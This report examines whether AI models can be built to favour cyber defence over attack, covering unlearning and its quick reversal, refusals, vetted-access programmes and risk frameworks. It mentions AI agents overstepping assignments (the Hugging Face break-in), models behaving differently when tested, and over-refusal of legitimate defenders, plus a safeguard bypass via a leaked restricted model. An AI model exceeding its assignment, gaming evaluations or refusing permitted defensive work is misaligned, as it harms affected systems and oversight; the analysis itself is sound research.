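The Glasswing firms' head start lasts only until attackers have a comparable model. A developer could avoid that problem with a model that is good at defence and bad at attack, because the developer could then give it to everyone. Whether anyone can build such a model depends on how many skills defence and attack share, and on whether training can strengthen defensive skills without also strengthening offensive ones.

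### How much the tasks overlap

Attackers and defenders need nearly the same skills to find and confirm a flaw. A model that could suspect flaws but not confirm them would overwhelm maintainers with unconfirmed reports.

Patching overlaps less with offensive skill. The model has to work out why the flaw is dangerous and whether a fix leaves another way in, which is also useful to an attacker. But it also has to keep the rest of the program working, which an attacker rarely cares about. On the BountyBench test, Codex CLI and Claude Code were almost equally good at patching but differed widely at exploiting, so the two skills don't improve at the same rate. Secure rewriting overlaps even less. CodeMender added memory limits throughout parts of libwebp without needing the location of any particular flaw.

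Log analysis and intrusion detection probably have the least in common with attack. Suppose someone logs in to an accountant's account at 3 a.m. from a country she has never visited before and downloads 40 gigabytes of files. Telling whether this is an intruder or the accountant working on holiday requires knowledge of what is normal at her company, which is of little use for breaking into another one. It also requires knowledge of how intruders behave, which does help attackers, because anyone who knows what raises an alarm can try to avoid it. But a model that could only analyze logs would not enable anyone to break into a network.

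Some tasks have both offensive and defensive uses, and developers disagree about how to classify them. Many companies distribute their software only as compiled binaries and keep the source code private. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company stops ordinary users from searching binaries for flaws because this is "more commonly an offensive technique". OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-Cyber to do this kind of analysis, and its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) presents the skill as help for defenders, who may need to examine malware or a supplier's product without the source code.

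### Choosing what the model learns

A developer can try to separate defensive and offensive skills during training. It can leave material about attacks out of the training text. It can also choose which tasks to reward, for instance by rewarding working patches and never rewarding exploits.

Filtering training data has worked to some extent in biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of small models. The models kept their unrelated abilities and resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material, even with 300 million tokens of text about such threats. But they could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. This is a bigger limitation in cybersecurity, because the model usually has the flawed code in its context, and an attacker needs it to reason about that code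 more than to recall facts about old attacks.

Google has come closest to choosing rewards and data for defence. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* says that Google prioritised fixing flaws over "offensive capabilities like exploitation" when it developed Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Google had fine-tuned the model's predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to find, validate and patch flaws, using a database of more than 700,000 open-source vulnerabilities and over ten years of fuzzing results. Popa and Flynn report that, in a test on Google's own systems, the predecessor then wrote an exploit that worked every time and got past two standard memory protections. This suggests that choosing rewards and data for defence may not be enough to keep a model from learning offence. Validation can involve writing exploits, so the training may well have included some practice at attack. Leaving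 validation out would separate the two skills more cleanly, but it would make the model much less useful.

Attack skill can also grow when a developer isn't aiming for it. Anthropic says it did not specifically train Claude Opus 5 for cybersecurity and attributes any such skill mostly to general improvement. With safeguards off, Anthropic compared it with the earlier Opus 4.8 and with Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model at attack:

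| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets where the model at least triggered a memory error | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits on those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Attempts that produced a working Firefox exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Complete exploits against V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated multi-stage operations solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

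Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws and clearly worse at exploiting them. This is some of the best evidence that the two skills can come apart. But the columns for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 point the other way. Without special cyber training, the newer model went from 22 working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts to 131. (The test left out the browser's sandbox, so these were not complete attacks on a user's computer.)

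Being weaker at exploits also didn't make Opus 5 much weaker at breaking into networks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found it about as capable as Mythos 5 in simulated attacks. Opus 5 took over one simulated company network in eight of ten attempts. The institute's networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker can make substantial progress without developing a new exploit. They also have no active defenders, which makes them easier to attack than most real companies' networks.

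Cybersecurity training can also improve general coding ability. Google says that rigorous training in cybersecurity was one of several causes of the coding and reasoning gains in both versions of Gemini 3.8, including the general-purpose one, but does not say how much it contributed. If the contribution was substantial, a developer that avoids cyber training gives up some ordinary programming ability that its competitors may keep.

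### Removing a skill after training

Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. Li, Pan, Gopal and colleagues (2024) built a standard test for it, *The WMDP Benchmark*, with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Of these, 1,987 concern cybersecurity. The researchers also proposed an unlearning method, RMU, which changes the model so that hazardous text produces scrambled internal activity while ordinary text produces nearly the same activity as before.

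On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, RMU cut accuracy on the cyber questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. Guessing would score 25%. Average accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. However, while the model kept its general knowledge of computer science, it lost much of its introductory knowledge of computer security, which anyone protecting a system needs.

The removal was also easy to reverse. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the hazardous abilities from models treated with RMU by training them on ten unrelated examples. An attacker needs access to the model's weights, or permission to train it further, to do this. Unlearning may therefore give less protection to models that anybody can download, which need it most, than to models that stay on the developer's servers.

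These results are old and come from small models. They also don't measure the skill at issue here. A model can lose its knowledge of which tool attackers use for a given job and still detect that a program copies 40 bytes into a space for 16. To remove that ability, a developer would have to damage the model's understanding of how memory works, which is also needed to write the code correctly. Multiple-choice questions about computer science would not show whether the model had become worse at writing working programs. A useful test would measure how well the same model writes exploits, patches and ordinary code before and after the removal.

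### What happened with Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic came close to running such a test on a commercial model in April 2026. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. In the announcement, Anthropic did not explain the method or claim that it worked, but it did say that Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks.

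The results are compatible with a modest success. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, TheZvi's commentary on the model's system card, says that Opus 4.7 was ahead of Opus 4.6 overall but similar in cybersecurity. If coding improved while cyber skill stayed flat, the experiment may have held cyber skill back. It is just as possible that this release's coding improvements happened not to help with attacks. Anthropic could find out by training a second copy of Opus 4.7 without the experiment and comparing the two, but its announcement gives no such comparison.

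Any reduction did not last into later models. Anthropic reported that, without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of the company's cyber tests, and that Opus 5 was far more capable still. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8 performed about the same as Opus 4.7, but anyone who got around the safeguards could have used the added capability.

### Refusing and being unable

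Most developers rely on training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and usually add separate filters that block requests or answers, but neither measure removes the model's offensive skill.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) reports that the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. With looser filters for a vetted user, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and tested it. It still declined to run the exploit against a live server, which GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to do. OpenAI says it trained this preview of the cyber model mainly "to be more permissive" and did not intend to make it much more capable.

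The gap was even wider in August. OpenAI measured how often its models would respond to requests for advanced work such as building chains of exploits or bypassing a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives these results:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, external filters removed | 2.0% |
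| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

With the filters removed, Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard step limit on ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws in V8 into full exploits. Sol therefore had offensive skill, and its poor results in this table came from having learned to refuse requests made in certain ways.

A developer can easily lift a refusal rule for a hospital's security team and keep it for everyone else, which it can't do with a skill it has removed. But a refusal rule depends on how a request looks, and defenders' requests look like attackers'. Many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Google had this problem when it tested models on scanning new changes to Chrome for flaws. Popa and Flynn left out competitors' models newer than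 Claude Opus 4.6 because those models' safeguards made them refuse the task.

Anthropic has tried to draw the line more precisely. It lets everyone use Opus 5 to search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks the same search in binaries. A monitor reads the model's internal activity, and a second model examines anything the monitor flags. Anthropic argues that attackers often lack the source code while defenders usually have it. This argument is reasonable for private software, but the restriction gives much less protection to Linux, Firefox or curl, whose source code anyone can read. AI developers have announced many of their most impressive discoveries in those programs.

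Anthropic has also changed which cyber tasks its filters allow. Claude Fable 5 blocked far more vulnerability searches than Opus 5, though their filters are otherwise similar. The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026) reports that by September, Anthropic had allowed the newer Fable 5.1 to look for flaws too, while sending requests for exploits, penetration testing and binary scanning to its Opus models. The boundary is a policy about what to permit, which a company can change within weeks, so it is little evidence of what the model can do.

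### What "defensive" means in the cyber models

Developers sell several specialised models as tools for defenders, but the word refers to different things.

| Model | What the developer trained it for | What makes it "defensive" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, April 2026 | Fewer refusals; analysis of binaries | The user and the purpose |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber preview, May 2026 | Mainly fewer refusals | The user and the purpose |
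| GPT-5.6-Cyber, August 2026 | Fewer refusals; finding zero-days; chaining exploits | The user and the purpose |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026 | Finding and exploiting flaws, helping with fixes, staying within the assignment | The user, and the model's restraint |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, September 2026 | Finding and fixing flaws ahead of exploiting them | The choice of skills, and the user |

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had made to decline fewer requests, it wrote that cyber capabilities are "inherently dual-use" and that the risk also depends on who has access. On this view, a model is defensive because of who uses it.

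OpenAI trained later versions for skill as well as permissiveness. It trained GPT-5.6-Cyber directly on finding unknown flaws and combining exploits. The model beat Sol at rating the severity of new flaws and at exploiting known ones on the ExploitGym test, but it did worse on an evaluation of finding flaws and reporting them well. OpenAI attributes the worse result to shorter, less detailed reports. This is a drawback in a defensive product because the report is the part of the work that only defenders need.

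GPT-6 Cyber showed a clearer gain in attack skill. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* gives 42.4% for the general-purpose Astra. Refusals alone do not explain Astra's lower score. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperformed Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra attempted them. The first customers came from Daybreak Red, the part of OpenAI's programme that The Vanguard USA describes as using such models for offensive red teaming, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. Red teaming helps defenders, but a model that is good at it is also good at attacking systems.

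OpenAI did separate skill from overreach in GPT-6 Cyber. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, the model left a service outside its assignment alone in 99.93% of runs, and in all runs when it had the safety instructions OpenAI uses in deployment. Its predecessor went outside the assignment in about 5% of runs. The result may overstate the model's restraint, because its training had included a simulation of the same incident. The Insider also notes that OpenAI still worries that models may recognise a test and behave differently. This restraint protects outsiders from actions the model takes on its own initiative, but not from a user who gives it a malicious assignment and lies about having permission.

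Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber is the only one of these models whose developer claims to have favoured defensive skills over offensive ones. It is good at repairing flaws. On its first attempt, it fixed 47.2% of the flaws in CWE-Bench, an external patching test, compared with 47.8% for a leading model that costs much more. Google also says its Chrome team got 2.6 times as many correct patches from it as from the best larger commercial models. The model is also excellent at finding flaws. SC Media reports that it scored 86.2% on CyberGym, a test with known vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, ahead of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

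To show that the separation worked, Google would need evidence that the model is worse at exploitation than its other skills would suggest. Google's announcement includes scores for finding and fixing flaws but none for writing exploits. Google also gives the model looser cyber safeguards than the general version and restricts it to trusted defenders. That restriction would hardly be necessary if the model were poor at attack.

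### Whether a partial separation would help

Training a model for defensive skill could be worthwhile even if attackers get some use from it, as long as it shifts the balance toward defenders. That looks feasible for some tasks. A small model that adds memory limits to old code, translates it into a safer language or watches a company's logs could save defenders a great deal of work and offer an intruder very little. A developer could give such a model to every volunteer project and water company without vetting anyone. Opus 5's results show that even a general model can match a stronger one at finding flaws while falling well short at exploiting them. An attacker using it would have to supply more of the exploitation skill, which remains scarce.

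This argument is convincing for the narrow tools but much weaker for models that search for flaws, because attackers can use more than one model. In the Firefox test in Anthropic's system card, for example, the newer models started from crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had found. In Anthropic's earlier tests, Opus 4.6 had turned a Firefox flaw into an exploit in only two of several hundred attempts, so by itself it looked like it gave defenders a large advantage. Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts when Anthropic gave it the same crashes. An attacker could likewise find a flaw through a permitted search of open-source code, then build the exploit with a downloadable model that has no safeguards.

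## Programmes that give vetted defenders wider access

A developer that can't separate a model's defensive skills from its offensive ones can still choose who uses the model. Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025) called this strategy differential access in *Asymmetry by Design*. It means shaping access to AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. They proposed three policies, stricter as the risk rises: promoting access, managing it, and denying it by default. Even under the strictest policy, defenders would get access first, so that they could prepare for attackers who later get similar capabilities.

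The strategy works only if the developer can tell defenders from attackers, the model does not leak to people the developer has turned away, and defenders use the model before attackers get a comparable one elsewhere.

Defenders admitted to these programmes probably have little time to use their advantage. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) estimates from past trends that open-weight models trail the best models by about eight months. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have models like Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. If the eight-month estimate is right, the advantage that began when Project Glasswing launched in April ends in early December, so an organisation admitted in June had at most six months to use it, and one admitted in October had two. A newer model would start another period of advantage, but only for defenders who are allowed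 to use it.

Ee and Kraprayoon support managed access but accept that it delays useful products, makes developers' claims about their models harder to check, and divides organisations into those that have the best tools and those that don't.

### How each programme chooses its members

Anthropic selected Glasswing's members itself. It began with about 50 organisations and in June announced about 150 more in over 15 countries. It looked for organisations whose code many others depend on, and estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements, which the June announcement does not specify.

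OpenAI let people apply to its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, from its start in February 2026. The programme was created partly to remedy false alarms. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, a weaker model, and that a programmer whose account they had flagged could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by proving their identity. OpenAI hoped very few users would need to join. By May, it was offering members fewer refusals across most defensive work, and in August it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

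Anthropic also had a Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. In October it merged this programme with Glasswing and created three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Glasswing's members moved to the highest tier and did not need new approval for the models they already used, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

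The table compares the programmes. Details of the current tiers come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's Daybreak overview for applicants.

| Programme or tier | Who can join | Proof required | What members may do | Monitoring and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, until October 2026 | Organisations that Anthropic selected | Compliance with Anthropic's security requirements | Use Mythos models to search and repair their software | The June announcement describes none |
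| Trusted Access for Cyber, May 2026 | Individuals and organisations | Identity check; login that resists phishing | Find and rank flaws, analyse malware and binaries, check patches | Misuse monitoring; blocks on stealing credentials and deploying malware |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults on a paid plan; organisations | Identity check and a physical security key for individuals; a review for organisations | Do defensive work with fewer refusals on some general models | Monitoring; authorised systems only |
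| Daybreak Red | Organisations, with a few individual exceptions | Separate approval and stronger verification | Write exploits and test systems by attacking them; use the cyber models | Monitoring; further approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo identification or business details; a description of the work | Respond to incidents, analyse malware, confirm flaws | Anthropic keeps data to check for misuse |
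| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of security testing; background checks on staff | Write exploits and carry out authorised attacks | Data kept; blocks on actions such as deploying ransomware |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | Test power grids, flight systems and similar targets | Data kept; fewest blocks |

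Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data, but organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme with no data kept. Anthropic then has less to examine if it later suspects misuse. Both companies forbid members to attack systems without permission, but they rely heavily on the member's word, because a request to test a client's network looks much the same whether or not the client agreed.

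### What the checks can prove

Max Justicz, co-founder of the startup Charge Robotics, told Fernholz of TechCrunch that he joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. Fernholz reports that Justicz, a security hobbyist, then gave GPT-5.6 Sol code in which he had once found a flaw and asked it to find others at least as bad. Two hours later, the model had found a severe vulnerability that could let attackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. Justicz reported it to the Debian Project, which maintains the code, and the project released a patch. There is no known evidence that anyone had exploited the vulnerability.

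The case is a good argument for wide access, because a programme limited to large companies would have excluded him. It also shows how little the vetting established. A driving licence identifies the applicant, which may deter some criminals and help investigators later, but it is not evidence of what the applicant intends to do. OpenAI has since required individuals to use a physical security key, which makes members' accounts harder to steal but does not prevent misuse by a dishonest member.

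Anthropic asks for more at its Red Team tier, though one of the routes looks easy. A testing firm can show expertise with a recent CVE credit in its own name. Now that AI models find so many software flaws, an attacker with a registered company could probably earn one. Anthropic reserves the right to refuse applicants even if they meet the listed criteria. It also requires controls such as background checks, but applicants attest to these themselves.

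Anthropic also leaves part of the vetting to approved organisations, whose administrators can add users without a new application. These users must meet the tier's security requirements, and at the two higher tiers they must also belong to the team named in the application. Defense Access has no default limit on the number of users.

Stricter checks keep out more attackers but also more defenders. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 50 of them criminals, and the check catches 90% of the criminals but wrongly rejects 5% of the defenders. It would then admit five criminals and turn away about 500 defenders. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage each of the five could do, which depends on what the access tier allows.

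### Members whose work is still refused

Justicz later said that OpenAI appeared to have "nerfed" Daybreak Blue, making it less useful for finding vulnerabilities. Fernholz gives no test results, but OpenAI's rules may explain Justicz's impression. Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and some GPT-6 models, while Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and the two GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards. A member who switched to one of these newer models would therefore lose the benefit of fewer refusals. If Justicz was still using GPT-5.6 Sol, which is still covered, OpenAI may have changed the filters instead.

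These rules weaken the head start that the programme is supposed to provide. Most security teams begin with Blue, which loosens safeguards only on models that OpenAI has already surpassed. OpenAI says it is working on extending the looser safeguards on Astra to Blue members.

Models may refuse even members of the right tier. OpenAI acknowledged that researchers had met persistent refusals even with GPT-5.5-Cyber. In OpenAI's August test, Sol refused nearly all the advanced requests, and Blue access made almost no difference. However, the requests concerned work such as exploit chains and bypassing logins, and Blue is meant for other tasks. Justicz's discovery shows that a Blue member could do valuable work despite such refusals.

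### Anthropic's 50-task test

Anthropic tested its tiers in October by running Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multi-stage attacks that a model has to plan and carry out. The model attempted each of ten challenges five times under each tier's safeguards.

Without access to the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34 (68%). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports almost the same success rate, 67.6%, without any safeguards.

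A company that tests clients' networks with their permission could complete 34 of these operations with Red Team Access, four with Defense Access and none as an ordinary customer. The test is of very little use to other defenders, because every task was an attack. A hospital's security team needs to know how often the safeguards interrupt its staff when they analyse malware or investigate a suspicious login. Anthropic could measure this by running legitimate defensive tasks at each tier and counting the refusals. It warns in its guidance that approved members may still find some permitted work blocked.

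The results are more useful for judging what a wrongly admitted attacker could do. Defense Access cut the success rate from 68% to 8%, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had an 8% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 57% chance of at least one success. The real figure could be much lower, since the four successes may all have come from one or two easy challenges, and repeated blocks should attract attention from Anthropic's monitors. It could also be higher for an attacker who needs help with only part of an operation, because an attempt counts as blocked even if the model did useful work before the safeguards blocked it.

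In this test, the safeguards at the Red Team tier blocked none of the 50 attempted attacks. Anthropic does block some actions at that tier in real time, including damage to physical systems, according to NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*. A criminal who gained this access could use nearly all of the model's skill at such attacks until somebody noticed.

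Anthropic concluded that the evaluations "give us confidence" that it can safely offer advanced capabilities to more defenders, The Hacker News reported. The evidence supports this conclusion reasonably well for Defense Access. The conclusion for Red Team Access depends on the vetting and monitoring, which the test did not cover.

### Leaks and misuse

The first known leak happened on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. A handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Mythos Preview, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. They kept using the model for about two weeks, apparently not for attacks,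 and still had access when Bloomberg reported on them.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The outsiders had used the model without obtaining a copy, so Anthropic could in principle cut off their access. But the incident shows that selecting partners carefully is not enough to prevent unauthorized access, since the outsiders got in through a contractor's environment without applying.

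David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. That reasoning is persuasive. He also said that if a random online group could get in, China had already done so. This is speculation, although a government intelligence service would certainly have a strong motive and would be better at avoiding notice.

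Neither company's programme rules mention any member using the access for an attack. This is weak evidence that no member has done so, because the rules are meant to explain how to join, and a careful attacker would disguise malicious work as an authorised test.

Honest members can also cause harm if a model exceeds its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI warns that reduced safeguards increase both this risk and the risk of misuse. It advises members to run the models in isolated environments and to turn on automatic review, which can block risky actions.

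### Who is left out

**Organisations in other countries.** All of Glasswing's first members were based in the United States, and IDM complained in April, in *Glasswing ANZ Shut Out, But OpenAI Opens a Door*, that none came from Australia or New Zealand. IDM saw OpenAI's programme as a more realistic route for defenders there because they could apply to it. Anthropic partly answered the complaint when it expanded Glasswing in June, and it promised to extend Glasswing's geographical reach much further.

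Some exclusions are deliberate. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an applicant's legal environment, including whether someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable, but acting on them can exclude a defender because of its government's behaviour. At the highest tier, the US government also takes part in reviewing every applicant, including a foreign power company that wants to test its own grid.

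Foreign defenders also risk losing access after being admitted. In 2026 the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 again by late August, but a hospital or bank that depended on the model would have needed a substitute in the meantime.

Ee and Kraprayoon are mainly worried about small organisations such as hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which often run old systems and can't compete for security staff. Glasswing's first partners were large and well resourced. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also found US federal agencies and infrastructure operators less involved in the developers' programmes. It noted that developers can't see the classified intelligence that might show who needs help first.

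Anthropic now accepts infrastructure operators of any size for Defense Access, including regional hospitals and municipal utilities, and aims to decide within two days. A small utility still needs somebody who can describe its security work, maintain the required login controls and act on what the model finds. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to pay both for tools that suit such organisations and for the engineers who install them. They cite a US programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated repair tools for hospitals and testing them on digital copies of hospital networks. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* also argues that trusted access has to come with rapid prioritisation and an effective repair process.

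The developers' other response is to give small organisations a model's results without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is riskiest because a malicious user can steer the model. Anthropic's partners' products would use Mythos 5 in the background and return only a patch or a security alert. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a similar programme for security vendors.

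This is probably the best way to reach a water company that has no security team. It also needs less vetting, at least when the customer receives only a patch or an alert. A product that lists vulnerabilities is riskier, because anyone can give it open-source code that other people's systems depend on. Either way, the vendors gain influence. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced capabilities, and therefore which security firms can compete.

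**Independent researchers.** Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue and Defense Access, but neither company accepts applications from them for its red-team tier. Defense Access lets a researcher confirm that a flaw is real, but Anthropic reserves exploit development for Red Team Access. This seriously limits people who live on bug bounties, because a maintainer may need to see a working exploit to be convinced that a bug matters, as the mainframe flaw in Linux showed. A self-employed tester could register a company, but without a credential such as a CVE credit or an accreditation, the company must be at least a year old and have two certified testers.

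The 50-task test helps justify the restriction, since a single dishonest member with Red Team Access could do a great deal of harm, and an individual has no employer to check on them. Keeping individual defenders out is harder to justify, however, if attackers can already use open-weight models with the refusals removed, as security professionals told TechCrunch. OpenAI says it wants to "dramatically expand Daybreak" to include independent researchers and open-source maintainers, but its rules give no date for opening Red to individual applicants.

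## Weighing defender benefit against attacker uplift in risk frameworks

Vetting users lowers the risk from a capable model without removing it, so a developer still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It could look only at attacker uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what attackers could do without it. Or it could subtract the benefit to defenders from that uplift and judge the difference, which is known as netting. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that firms "must also weigh and consider defender benefits". The members' own frameworks differ a good deal in whether and where they do this.

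### Where a benefit can count

Suppose a model can break into well-protected company networks and is also very good at repairing old code. Its developer could count the repairs at three points:

- **The threshold.** The developer defines dangerous capability as a balance between attack and defence, so a model that helps defenders enough never crosses the line.
- **The test of safeguards.** The model crosses the line, but the developer accepts weaker safeguards because of what defenders gain.
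- **The release decision.** The developer accepts that a serious risk remains after safeguards, and releases the model because it thinks the benefits are greater.

If a developer counts the benefit to defenders in the threshold, the stricter rules can end up never applying. The benefit is easier to dispute when the developer counts it in the release decision instead, provided it publishes the risk it is accepting.

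The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026).

| Developer | Cyber threshold | Test of safeguards | Release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attack ability only | Counts the risk from rivals' models, but not benefits | Leadership decides on the advice of a safety group |
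| Anthropic | None | No set standard for cyber | Must explain whether benefits justify the risks |
| Google | Added harm from attacks | Counts rivals' models; expects defenders to adapt if a model is stolen | Aims to balance safety with innovation |

### Benefits in the threshold

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. How much it helps defenders does not affect whether it meets this threshold. OpenAI's reason for the threshold is that such a model may upset the current balance between attack and defence. OpenAI also commits to contributing to better defensive tools once a model reaches High, in addition to applying the safeguards.

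Google's threshold is harder to interpret. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The more natural reading does not count benefits to defenders, because Google refers to uplift to attacks. But if the same model also prevented many attacks, total harm might not rise, so the threshold could also be read as counting those benefits.

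Meta provides the clearest example of a developer that defines a risk threshold partly by what defenders can do. In the list of thresholds that Frontier Model Forum compiled for January 2026, one of Meta's three covers a model that automatically finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them". A model with the same attack skill could meet this threshold one year but not the next, if defenders had learned to patch within hours. This is reasonable because the harm depends on who is faster, but it means that someone has to measure the defenders as well as test the model. If "patch" means releasing a fix, a model could fall short of the threshold while many servers still ran the flawed version.

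Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The Forum's January list still included an Anthropic threshold for models that significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks, but Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, less than two months before it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company may still analyse cyber risk in its regular reports, and it did restrict Mythos Preview, so the missing threshold does not mean it lacks caution. But outsiders have no published cyber threshold to judge that caution by.

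A threshold also needs a baseline against which to measure uplift. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. When OpenAI chooses which risks to track, it asks whether the harm was already possible with earlier tools, such as those of 2021. Amazon counts only uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools", according to the Forum's list, so each rival's release raises its baseline. If ten successive models each made attackers 10% more productive, attackers would end up about 2.6 times as productive, but under a moving baseline perhaps none of the models would count as a material step.

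### Benefits in the test of safeguards

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's leaders, judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considers the model's capability, the ways the model could cause harm, how well the safeguards work, and the risk that other companies' models already create. Defender benefit is not on this list. Trusted access is relevant as a safeguard, because OpenAI can argue that the people it admits will not use the model to cause severe harm.

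AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises these rules for generally not stating how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This vagueness also affects netting, because if nobody has written down how much risk is acceptable, a belief that defenders badly need the model can make the safeguards seem sufficient even if the company never gives it as a reason.

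Google uses the defensive argument more openly in its rules for protecting models from theft. It accepts that well-resourced governments might want to steal a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but it recommends security designed mainly against insiders and well-funded groups outside government. Google argues that stronger protection is probably not worth the harm to innovation, given "the potential for automated cyber-defense" and society's ability to adapt. It recommends considerably stronger security for models that could fully automate its AI researchers' work.

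This is the most direct use of defender benefit in the three frameworks, and it depends on a prediction that, after a theft, defenders would patch or otherwise protect their systems before the thieves could do severe damage. That may be realistic for a large cloud company, but it is much less realistic for a water company that has to wait months for a safe time to install an update. Google also allows weaker security where it judges that the benefits of publicly releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks, though such a release could not be reversed.

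### Benefits in the release decision

Anthropic is the most explicit about weighing benefits against risks. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks it has identified, and why. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. This is an advantage over a framework that reports only the net result, because readers can accept the risk estimate and still reject the conclusion.

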